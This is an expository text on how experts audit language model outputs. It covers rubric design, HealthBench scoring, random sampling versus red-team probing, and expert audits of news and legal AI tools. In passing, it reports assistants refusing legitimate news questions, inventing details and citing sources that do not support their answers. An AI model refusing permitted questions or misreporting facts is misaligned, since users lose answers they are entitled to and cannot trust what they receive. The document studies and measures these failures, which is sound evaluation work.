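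## How do experts turn professional standards into criteria for judging outputs?

A pharmacist may need only a few seconds to see that a chatbot's reply about painkillers is dangerous. In an audit, the pharmacist also has to write down why, precisely enough that a colleague would reach the same verdict on that reply. Experts usually do this with a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions, and often points, for judging an output. Auditors can then apply the same criteria to the chatbot's later replies.

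### Building a rubric

Experts start with real tasks when they write criteria. Someone who asks what to take for a sore knee may not think to mention that they take warfarin, while an exam question would include it. If auditors collect only exam questions, the experts may never write a criterion that the model should ask which other medicines the person takes.

Experts then write down what a good reply should include and avoid. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, recommend doing this before reading any outputs, so that the criteria come from professional standards rather than from a particular reply. Next, the experts rate a sample of outputs, revise any criteria that prove vague or wrong, and add any they forgot.

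A good criterion describes something a rater can find in the text. Two pharmacists may disagree about whether a reply is "appropriately cautious", but they will rarely disagree about whether it mentions black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. Experts can also weight the criteria by importance. A short rubric for the question about warfarin and a sore knee might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
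|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen taken with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | +5 |
| Names signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 |
| Gives a paracetamol dose above the safe daily maximum | −8 |

Finally, experts who did not write the rubric should apply it independently to the same outputs. If they disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, or the profession itself may be divided, which rewording cannot fix. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that summarise clinical evidence, includes a quick check for badly worded criteria. The judge is given an empty answer and must mark every criterion "not met". The criterion "does not recommend ibuprofen" would fail this check, because an empty answer satisfies it. The table avoids this problem by describing the fault and deducting points for it.

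Auditors also have to choose between one rubric for all tasks and a separate one for each. *WHBench* (2026) applies the same 23 criteria to every question about women's health, which makes scores easy to compare across questions. But with shared criteria, raters can only check whether a reply mentions important drug interactions, and they have to know which ones matter. A rubric for a single question can list a specific interaction, such as the one between ibuprofen and warfarin, so raters need less knowledge, but writing a rubric for each question takes more work.

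### Other ways to record a judgement

Experts can also judge outputs without a list of criteria. The main formats differ in what they reveal and how much time they take.

| Format | What the expert does | What it reveals | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall scale | Scores the whole reply, for example from 1 to 5 | General quality | Quick, but gives no reason for the score |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two replies | Small differences between systems | Both replies may be unsafe, and ten systems make 45 pairs |
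| Checklist | Marks each criterion as met or not met | Which requirements a reply fails, including omissions | Slow to write, and misses faults that are not on the list |
| Error marking | Highlights and labels each fault in the text | Where the faults are, including unexpected ones | Slowest to apply, and an omission leaves no text to highlight |

If two replies both recommend ibuprofen to the person on warfarin, an expert making a pairwise choice must still pick one as the better reply. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that experts spend their time on slower work, such as highlighting errors and noting missing information, instead of quick grades and rankings. They base this advice on a theory of how people think and did not compare the formats in a study.

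The formats also work well in sequence. Experts can mark errors in a small sample to find out what goes wrong, then turn the recurring errors into a checklist for a larger one. OpenAI does something similar. According to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and their feedback becomes rubrics.

### What experts notice that others do not

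Lay users and language models can write criteria too, and they cost less than experts. To compare the three, Szymanski and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received dietary advice or tutoring, and also used five language models. Each participant worked on three scenarios from one field, such as diet advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. Participants and models first read only the prompt and wrote criteria for a good answer. Then they read three model outputs and added or revised criteria.

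The experts' criteria contained knowledge that was not in the prompt. One dietitian required recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. Lay users wanted plain language, clear layout and food they could afford. The models' criteria mostly restated the task, such as "The response correctly states the quadratic formula."

The counts for nutrition show the differences. Each cell gives the average number of criteria written before seeing any outputs, then the average number added or revised afterwards.

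| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | none | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking the person follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | none |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

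The models wrote the most criteria about dietary information, but none of their criteria required asking the person a question. Dietitians thought of this requirement at once, because advice that is correct in general can be wrong for a person with a particular history. But none of the dietitians wrote a criterion about clarity until they had seen unclear answers.

Criteria from experts and models sometimes contradicted each other. One model, given the outputs, produced a criterion that answers should explain the glycaemic index (a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar), while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try the next one, while a model's criterion was that the hint should fully break down the remaining steps. An auditor who used the model's criterion would give a higher score to a chatbot that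 gave the steps the teacher wanted to leave to the student.

The groups were small. The models date from 2024 and had minimal instructions, so newer models might write more specific criteria. The researchers also did not test whether the experts' criteria lead to more reliable scores.

### Criteria drift

People often change their criteria once they see outputs, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) named "criteria drift". In the nutrition scenarios, one dietitian had already ruled out certain diets for weight loss, then read an output that recommended others and added "Should not include paleo diet; should not include carb cycling". The dietitian's professional standards had probably not changed, but nobody can list every bad diet in advance, and reading the output showed the dietitian two that were missing.

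This is why experts can't finalise a rubric before any testing. It also means a rubric can go out of date, because a new model may make mistakes the old one never made. *Who Validates the Validators?* points out that any change to a system, including a switch to a new model, can cause further drift.

But some drift makes a rubric worse. After reading the outputs, all three groups in Szymanski and colleagues' study (experts, lay users and language models) began to write criteria that described features already in them, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The language models were especially prone to this and, unlike the experts and lay users, did not add criteria for things the outputs had left out. The researchers compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training data. A rubric revised in this way may favour the system whose outputs the experts read.

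Auditors can use held-out data, as in the evaluation of predictive models. Experts revise the rubric on one set of outputs, freeze it, and score a fresh set. If the fresh set contains a danger that the rubric doesn't cover, the auditor can report it separately. Changing the rubric during scoring would mean judging early and late outputs by different standards, unless someone rescored the early ones.

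### How a teaching chatbot lost its experts

Even a team that wants expert criteria may struggle to get them. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026), a researcher spent 12 weeks in 2025 as a member of a team at a private American university. The team's three developers were building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The experts were consultants at the university's teaching centre, whose job is to give such advice.

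The developers first wanted to record real consultations, both to train the chatbot and to have good answers to compare with its replies. But recording could have discouraged instructors from speaking openly, and the centre saw little benefit in it. The developers then staged conversations with four participants, but these produced too little material and needed heavy editing. Next they built a simulated instructor that asked questions, and 18 experts typed replies. This produced more than 130 dialogues, still too few for training, so the developers generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on them. They ran out of time to check these directly.

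Each step made the data easier to collect but less like a real consultation. The experts found the simulator repetitive, and one could manage only two or three dialogues at a time. One consultant said that instructors sometimes feel vulnerable when they come in and need confidentiality. A typed exchange with a simulated instructor is unlikely to show how a consultant handles such a situation.

The developers drafted criteria from online guides to good practice and found the draft too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. The experts edited the draft, compared the chatbot's replies with scores from a language model that applied the criteria, and tried the chatbot themselves. Some found it hard to remember to judge the criteria and not the chatbot. They also couldn't see how an edit would change the scores, so they mostly made small changes to the wording.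 One expert suggested editing the criteria live, with new scores appearing immediately.

The team asked experts to rate full conversations, but the work proved too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria. The study did not test this belief, and the developers had earlier said they lacked the expertise to write good criteria.

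The developers also discounted criteria on which most scores were perfect, because those didn't help distinguish their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This makes sense for comparing two models but would be a mistake in a safety audit, where a criterion about dangerous doses is needed even if every model passes it. The study covers a single university team, but the team's shortcuts came from shortages of time and experts that other teams are likely to face.

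### Catalogue descriptions

Archivists have different standards. A catalogue entry for an old photograph might name the wrong person, or describe the picture accurately but in words that the people in it would find insulting. PHAWM, the participatory auditing project, used its cultural heritage workshops to explore how professionals might audit AI-generated descriptions.

At the first workshop, in December 2024, participants sorted their concerns about AI, rated the risks, developed audit scenarios and sketched an interface for an auditing tool (Bartliff, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI for Cultural Heritage*). *Participatory harm auditing of generative-AI for use in cultural heritage* (O'Hara, Soufan and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2025 workshop on how professionals could identify and assess such concerns, held to find measures for an audit. Another workshop that month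 was designed to let participants apply the project's audit method and suggest improvements (Bartliff, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Participatory harm auditing of generative AI in cataloguing and description*).

This sequence follows the early steps of building a rubric, from concerns to measures to a trial. The published descriptions give the workshops' aims and activities but no results, so it is not yet clear whether archivists found measures that work.

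### HealthBench

The best-known large rubric for language models is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to write. Each conversation has its own criteria, about ten on average. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions.

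A model writes the next reply in a conversation, and a second language model, the grader, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for all the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points available. The warfarin rubric above works in the same way. Suppose a reply warns about ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol, but gives too high a dose and doesn't mention signs of bleeding. It meets the first, second and last criteria, so its score is

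(10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 7/20 = 35%.

If the reply also named the signs of bleeding, it would score 12/20, or 60%, despite the overdose, while a safe but incomplete reply that only warned about ibuprofen would score 50%. If a reply had to pass every criterion, the dangerous one could not outscore the safe one.

The choice between these rules strongly affects results. PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on tasks in electronic health records, counts a case as a success only if the agent passes every checkpoint. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical AI tests, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 89% of all checkpoints but only 61% of cases.

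At 30 seconds per criterion, one round of grading a single model on HealthBench by hand would take about 400 hours. OpenAI therefore used GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its grades with physicians' grades on the same replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

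The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with and the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader matches. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. If physicians marked 80% of criteria as met, a grader that always answered "met" would be right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

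This check covered only part of the rubric. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), the comparison used 60,896 physician grades, all on 34 criteria that many conversations share. Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* reused HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, and 85% of the criteria it applied were single-conversation criteria. The grader may do just as well on these, but the published agreement doesn't cover them.

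Physicians who wrote their own answers without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals. When they worked from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 48%, about the same as the models alone (49%). The 13% is weak evidence that doctors give bad advice, because a rubric with so many criteria for completeness favors long answers and doctors tend to write short ones. In *WHBench*, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500.

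### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI addressed some of these problems in a second test, for questions that clinicians ask at work. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) contains 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 candidates, that cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians worked on each rubric over three phases. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for health care providers, one physician wrote the conversation and the rubric, another reviewed them, and a final review settled any ambiguities.

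The new test also penalises length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = *s* − 0.0000294 × (*ℓ* − 2,000),

where *s* is the score from the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *ℓ* is the number of characters in the answer. An answer of 4,400 characters loses about 7 percentage points. This makes it harder to score well by mentioning everything, but the size of the penalty is itself a judgement about how much a clinician's reading time is worth.

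For comparison, physicians in the relevant specialty answered every task with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that they scored 43.7 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a chatbot for medical work. ChatGPT for Clinicians had its largest lead over the physicians in writing and documentation (64.1 against 32.1) and a smaller one in patient care (51.0 against 42.7), according to OpenMFM. By November 2026, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.1 on its own, according to *KMed-31B Technical Report*.

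These scores don't show how often either group would be right in a clinic. The researchers deliberately included more tasks that OpenAI's recent models had done poorly on, and in about a third of the tasks physicians were trying to make the model fail. This selection probably lowers the scores of OpenAI's models more than those of its competitors. On the other hand, OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and supplied the grader.

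Technical choices also affect scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, tested their company's medical system, which scored 61.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that 115 of the 525 tasks include a follow-up question. When their system saw only the last message, its score fell by 5 to 6 points, because the rubrics are written for a model that has read the whole conversation.

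Physicians have also compared answers directly, which gives some evidence that the models' lead does not come only from the rubric. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that a panel of physicians had rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above other physicians' answers on every quality it assessed, including accuracy and completeness. OpenAI ran this comparison too, using different conversations and a newer model.

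### Who counts as an expert

All of these rubrics depend on the experts' knowledge of the subject, which a professional title doesn't guarantee. *HealthBench Professional* matched physicians to tasks by specialty. The panel for *WHBench* included gynaecologists and fertility nurses, but also orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training, whose knowledge of women's health may be much less specialised. In *EvidenceAgentBench*, the author drafted the rubrics and discloses that physicians had not finished reviewing them when the first version appeared, so readers can take this into account when interpreting the scores.

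Some relevant knowledge comes from outside any profession. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (Kahn and Kohli, 2024) distinguishes domain experts, who have training in a field, from experiential experts, who live with the situation in question or are close to someone who does. An experiential expert who has taken warfarin for ten years may know that many patients call it a "blood thinner" and would not recognise the drug's name in a warning.

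Kahn and Kohli's main example comes from Togo, where the government used machine learning and mobile phone records to decide who should receive cash payments during the Covid-19 pandemic. Specialists in privacy and development worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the data. People in rural villages worried about what would happen if their spouse, household or neighbours saw their data. A rubric written by the specialists alone could have approved a system that let a husband see his wife's call records.

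The researchers almost missed this because they first asked villagers to imagine good and bad uses of phone data, and often got blank stares. They then explained the data with pictures and stories, and asked how people would feel if particular people could see their records. Villagers had plenty to say about that, because the question was about their own lives and, unlike the first, didn't require knowledge of data systems.

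An audit can divide the work in the same way. Pharmacists can write the criteria on doses and interactions, and patients can write the criteria on whether they could understand and follow the advice. The two groups may still disagree, for example if pharmacists want a full list of warnings and patients say they would stop reading halfway. Kahn and Kohli offer no general rule for settling such conflicts. They would defer to one kind of expert in some cases and combine both views in others.

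## How do auditors look for failures when the possible inputs cannot be listed?

Pharmacists can use a rubric to judge a chatbot's replies, but someone still has to decide which questions to ask. Since people can type anything, auditors can test only a tiny share of the possible questions, and what they can conclude depends on how they choose that share.

### Sampling, test sets and probing

Auditors can draw a random sample of actual user questions. They can also write a structured test set, which covers a planned list of cases, such as each common painkiller combined with each medicine that interacts with it. A third method is probing, which means choosing inputs to bring out failures. Companies usually call this red teaming when the testers act as adversaries.

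| How auditors choose inputs | Question this answers | What finding no failures means |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | How often does the system fail in use? | The failure rate is probably below a limit set by the sample size |
| Structured test set | Which of the listed cases does the system handle? | The system handled those cases on those runs |
| Probing | Can these auditors find a failure, and what brings it out? | These auditors found none with the effort they made |

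The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried a similar division on real applications. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to stress-test an application, and field testing to see how people normally use it. NIST (2025) then published example scores from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Based on annotators' labels, a meal planner scored 6.3 in model testing, 3.7 in red teaming and 3.6 in field testing, while a travel planner scored 0.7, 3.5 and 3.1. Model testing therefore made the meal planner look riskier than the other methods did, and the travel planner safer. However, it used only eight fixed prompts for the meal planner and five for the travel planner, so a few difficult or easy prompts could change its scores a lot.

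### What 300 safe replies can prove

Suppose auditors draw 300 questions at random from a chatbot's real traffic, and pharmacists find no dangerous replies. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* questions is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate *p* is about 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 questions is about 5%. If the auditors see none, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For *n* questions, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

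The limit holds only if the auditors sample the questions independently from the kind of use they want to describe, and if the pharmacists recognise every failure. It may also be too high to reassure anyone, since a chatbot that answers 100,000 questions about medicines a day could still give almost 1,000 dangerous replies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 questions, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes per reply.

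Suppose a pharmacist instead writes 300 probes and again finds no failures. The formula no longer applies, because the pharmacist did not draw the probes at random from any population. If all 300 are about maximum doses, the pharmacist learns almost nothing about how the chatbot handles drug interactions. Even if the probes are harder than ordinary questions, passing them does not show that the chatbot will do better in use, because a pharmacist's idea of a hard question may differ from what is hard for the chatbot. It could handle a rare interaction correctly and then fail when a drug name is misspelt.

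Published collections of probes can also be very unlike ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared public red-teaming prompts with everyday traffic. On a measure of shared wording, the red-teaming prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the everyday prompts. The red-teaming prompts may still resemble what real attackers type, but the paper did not test this because little data on real attacks is public.

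A high failure rate among probes is just as hard to interpret. If 30 of the pharmacist's 300 probes fail, that does not mean the chatbot fails 10% of the time in use. A pharmacist who finds one fault and writes 20 more questions about it will raise the percentage even though the chatbot has not changed.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is a meaningful estimate only if the testers define which attacks they are sampling from, under what conditions, and what counts as success. The number of attempts also matters. A probe that works 10% of the time has a 96% chance of working at least once in 30 attempts, so the same system could appear to have a failure rate of 10% or 96%, depending on whether testers try the probe once or 30 times. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to comparing two-year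 survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results with no failures or almost none. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A reported 0% may not mean zero failures, since one failure in 300 rounds down to 0%.

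Random sampling has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare but serious cases. If one question in 1,000 mentions warfarin, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of containing even one such question. The chatbot could give a dangerous answer to every person on warfarin and still probably pass. Auditors can fix this by sampling at random within groups of questions and then weighting each group by how common it is:

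failure rate in use = sum over groups of (share of use × failure rate in the group).

Suppose 0.1% of the questions put to the chatbot are about warfarin, and it fails on 40% of those and 0.5% of all others. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.5%, or about 0.54%. This is barely higher than the rate for the other questions, so auditors should also report the failure rate on warfarin questions. The calculation would be wrong if a pharmacist had picked the hardest warfarin questions instead of drawing them at random.

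For conversations about mental health, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports estimates from real traffic separately from results on difficult test sets. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built these tests around cases its models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

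*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares two ways to forecast how often a model will fail in use. In the first, a newer model, such as GPT-5.4, writes the next reply in a uniform random sample of real conversations with an earlier model. The second uses prompts that also came from real use but were selected for difficulty. The random sample gave the better forecast in six of nine categories of forbidden content, including all four in which the failure rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only two of the five in which it changed less. Nine categories are not many, but the result supports using random samples to estimate failure rates. Difficult prompts can still be better for finding out what goes wrong.

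### How experts probe

Auditors who probe a model need ideas about where to look. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how experts get these ideas. Six researchers thought aloud as they searched for failures in a predictive model that labelled text as positive or negative. Each had 20 minutes to find failures from scratch and another 20 to build on known ones. All six had studied the social effects of algorithms for more than seven years, so their expertise was in how AI causes harm, not in a field such as medicine or law.

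The experts started with groups of tests based on what they already knew. One remembered research showing that language models struggle with negation. Another tried sarcastic film reviews and religious stereotypes. Those who audited a version of the model for employee reviews wrote tests about new hires and underperforming staff.

When a test failed, the experts looked for the reason. One found that the model gave a positive label to a sentence about a best friend who got married without inviting the writer. The expert hypothesized that the model would make the same mistake whenever a sentence began happily and ended badly. Another expert formed a similar hypothesis after testing a sentence about employees who do their best but are always late.

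A pharmacist could probe the painkiller chatbot in the same way. While testing drug interactions, they might notice that it misses the danger when someone mentions a "blood thinner". Perhaps it recognises drug names but not everyday descriptions. To check, the pharmacist could ask the same question using "warfarin", a brand name and "blood thinner" in turn. If only the "blood thinner" version fails, they can try other everyday terms, such as "water tablets" (drugs that make the body lose fluid, which can also be risky with ibuprofen). If those fail too, the pharmacist has found a general fault, which helps a developer more than one bad reply. To learn how often the fault affects people, auditors would sample the real traffic for questions that use such terms.

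Rastogi and colleagues turned the experts' strategies into templates for a tool in which a language model suggests new tests. Six employees of a technology company used the tool for half an hour each. Three audited another text classifier, and three a question-answering bot that ran on GPT-3. They saved about 1.7 tests a minute, and roughly half were failures. For example, the bot answered that there was no scientific proof that the Earth is round. Participants also tested the same hypothesis on different topics. One suspected that the classifier labelled any explanation of a stigmatised situation as negative, and tested this on criminal records and then on religion.

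Some participants looked only for evidence that they were right. Two who believed the bot couldn't do arithmetic did not save the sums it got right. Without a record of the successes, nobody can tell whether a model fails at all arithmetic or only at some of it. The pharmacist's question that names warfarin avoids this problem because it shows where the chatbot succeeds. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the templates helped.

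### Coverage

Coverage is how much of the range of relevant inputs and uses an audit has tested. Auditors can track it by counting the tests in each cell of a grid, for example one with medicines as rows and types of patient as columns. They can easily spot an empty cell, but the grid won't help them notice a medicine that nobody thought to include.

Even in a well-filled cell, auditors can miss a prompt that fails only some of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the first few results to predict which prompts are most likely to have undetected failures, then using the remaining runs on those prompts instead of repeating every prompt equally often.

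Recruiting more people can fill some of the gaps, since different auditors look in different places. The six employees in Rastogi and colleagues' study created 27 topics of their own, and only two overlapped. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a larger group, 45 university students, to look for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The students came from fields such as engineering, design and public policy, and the researchers did not choose them for professional knowledge of any field where people use the images.

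Each student audited for 40 minutes, then had three weeks to discuss the findings in an online forum. The WeAudit website showed images from two prompts side by side. It also showed examples from earlier expert audits and the topics other students had covered. Its report form had fields for what the student had seen, whom it could harm and what a better result would look like.

The students submitted 164 reports, and 74% involved comparing prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with images of Pakistani people until they appeared beside images of Indian people, which were much better in quality. As in the hiring experiments that changed only an applicant's name, the comparison revealed a problem that was hard to see in one output.

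But the students' coverage was uneven, even though the website highlighted neglected topics and 12 students said that seeing what others had covered encouraged them to explore something different. Of the 205 tags they used to name affected groups, 69% were race or gender. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported more problems per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), though keen students may have done more of both. But students who viewed many examples also often submitted slight variations on them.

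Deng and colleagues then had 84 crowdworkers check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers understood why the student found an output harmful. In a few cases, most checkers saw no harm but all the researchers did. The researchers suspect that these reports came from students in marginalised groups with few members among the checkers. An auditor who kept only the reports that most checkers agreed with would discard these, which are the kind of finding a wider group of auditors is supposed to provide.

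Ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI at companies also reviewed the reports. They found the explanations of who might be harmed especially useful, and several said they would decide what to fix first based on how surprised forum members were. They worried about how to pay auditors fairly, because students had explored about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted.

### When AI helps people search

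A language model can suggest questions much faster than a person. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied what happens when AI also helps judge and report the results. Their system, Human-Agent Audit Collaboration, has one AI tool that suggests questions, another that flags possible failures and a third that drafts reports. The human auditor chooses which questions to send and makes the final decisions.

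In February 2026, 71 students from one university course used the system to audit a shopping assistant. Most had never done red teaming. The researchers chose students to approximate ordinary users, so the study did not test domain experts in retail or product safety. Each student spent 12 minutes auditing with the AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the tools first. The students looked for eight types of failure, including dangerous recommendations, invented product details and ignored budgets.

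On average, the students recorded failures in 14.2% of their attempts with AI help and 4.0% without it. Thirty students had a higher rate with the tools, six had a lower one, and 35 found no failures either way. With AI, the average student tried more strategies (3.3 against 2.5) and more types of product (3.1 against 2.5), but did not clearly cover more types of failure. The class as a whole had already covered every strategy and failure type without AI, so the tools broadened individual searches more than the group's.

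It is less certain that the tools more than tripled the discovery of real failures, because the students decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and with AI help they saw the flagging tool's assessment before they submitted their report. Even among questions that students wrote themselves, the success rate was 12.9% with the tools available and 4.4% without them. The students may have learned to write better questions from the AI's suggestions, but the flags may also have made them quicker to call a reply a failure. To separate these effects, experts would have to judge all the conversations without knowing which ones had involved AI help, which the study did not do.

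The students relied heavily on the AI's assessments. The flagging tool reported a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and the students chose the same failure category in 264 of those. They recorded only 51 successes, so they didn't accept every flag as a real failure. But they rated 43% of the attempts with AI help as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of those without. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. Reports were longer with AI help (a median of 52 words against 16), but one student admitted spending little time thinking about them.

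The suggested questions helped students who didn't know where to start, and 24 said they had considered ideas they might otherwise have missed. Six said the suggestions had narrowed their thinking. The AI tools and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may also share blind spots.

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four practitioners who evaluate AI in online retail. All four wanted to know how often attempts had succeeded and where, but their other priorities differed. One looked at severity first and another at the most common type of failure. A third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare. The practitioners also wanted to repeat successful probes after a fix, which requires a record of the whole conversation and its context.

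The practitioners also worried about the AI tools themselves. They asked when the tool that suggested questions had last been updated and whether its ideas were becoming repetitive. Updates matter for repeated audits because if a new version of the flagging tool misses more failures, the shopping assistant will seem to have improved even if it hasn't.

### When local knowledge determines what counts as a failure

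More auditors and faster tools don't help if nobody involved can recognise the failure. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026) explored this problem in Hawai'i, where public schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. In March 2025, the researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools on O'ahu. The educators discussed outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini and sketched tools that could help them find problems.

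One output was a maths puzzle for fifth graders in Honolulu about three friends picking pineapples. Any maths teacher could spot the error that one of the friends would have to pick 4.8 pineapples. Many of the educators also objected to the pineapples themselves. Plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, and one participant said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". These educators would have preferred something from their students' own lives, such as *kalo* (taro).

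Other failures were mistakes or omissions that an outsider could easily miss. A ChatGPT answer about Captain James Cook mentioned his welcome in Hawai'i, the growing tensions and his death there. It left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians. One teacher had used ChatGPT to organise *mo'olelo* (traditional stories) and noticed that it had confused two stories about the figure Maui.

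Sometimes there was no single correct version to check against. Hawaiian proverbs and stories can have several interpretations, so educators in one workshop wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person. They designed a tool that would show the writer's line of teachers, which an ordinary citation leaves out.

The educators did not all recognise the same problems. Some in the second workshop saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle, and participants there said they had not heard of the *'ohe kapala*, a carved bamboo stamp that an AI-generated image had misrepresented. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop said that many new teachers from the mainland would use the image without questioning it. The workshops produced examples and designs but did not test a tool or measure a failure rate. Still, they suggest that a panel of only newly arrived teachers could have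 approved the image.

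## What have expert audits of language models found?

The educators in Hawai'i found faults that a newly arrived teacher could miss, but they did not count how often those faults occur. Experts in news, law, medicine, archives and research have done such counts.

### News answers

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. The BBC led the study, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the criteria included accuracy, sourcing, separating opinion from fact, and giving enough context.

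The broadcasters asked the assistants common questions, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and "Can Trump run for a third term?", according to the German broadcaster DW (2025). The journalists checked the answers against their own knowledge and professional sources, without knowing which assistant had written which answer.

EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. These two shares add up to 51%, so at least 6% of the answers had both problems.

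Sourcing also explains much of the difference between the assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three averaged about 35%, assuming each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers. A companion BBC/EBU toolkit describes other faults, including an overconfident tone, refusals to answer legitimate questions, and answers that changed too easily when the question was reworded.

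In the BBC's own smaller study, published in February 2025, more than half of the answers had significant issues. The later round used the same method and showed a slight improvement, according to DW. Some of that change could come from the added countries and languages rather than from improvements in the assistants.

The journalists had no human answers to rate alongside the AI ones, which is the biggest gap in the design. They would surely have found faults in some short summaries by colleagues too, but nobody knows how many. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because the assistants draw on their reporting and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but it could not correct for a general suspicion of AI answers.

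### Legal research tools

A language model can also cite a real, relevant source that does not support its answer. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford showed this in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), an audit of AI research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. In 2024, they put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Researchers with legal training judged the answers. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

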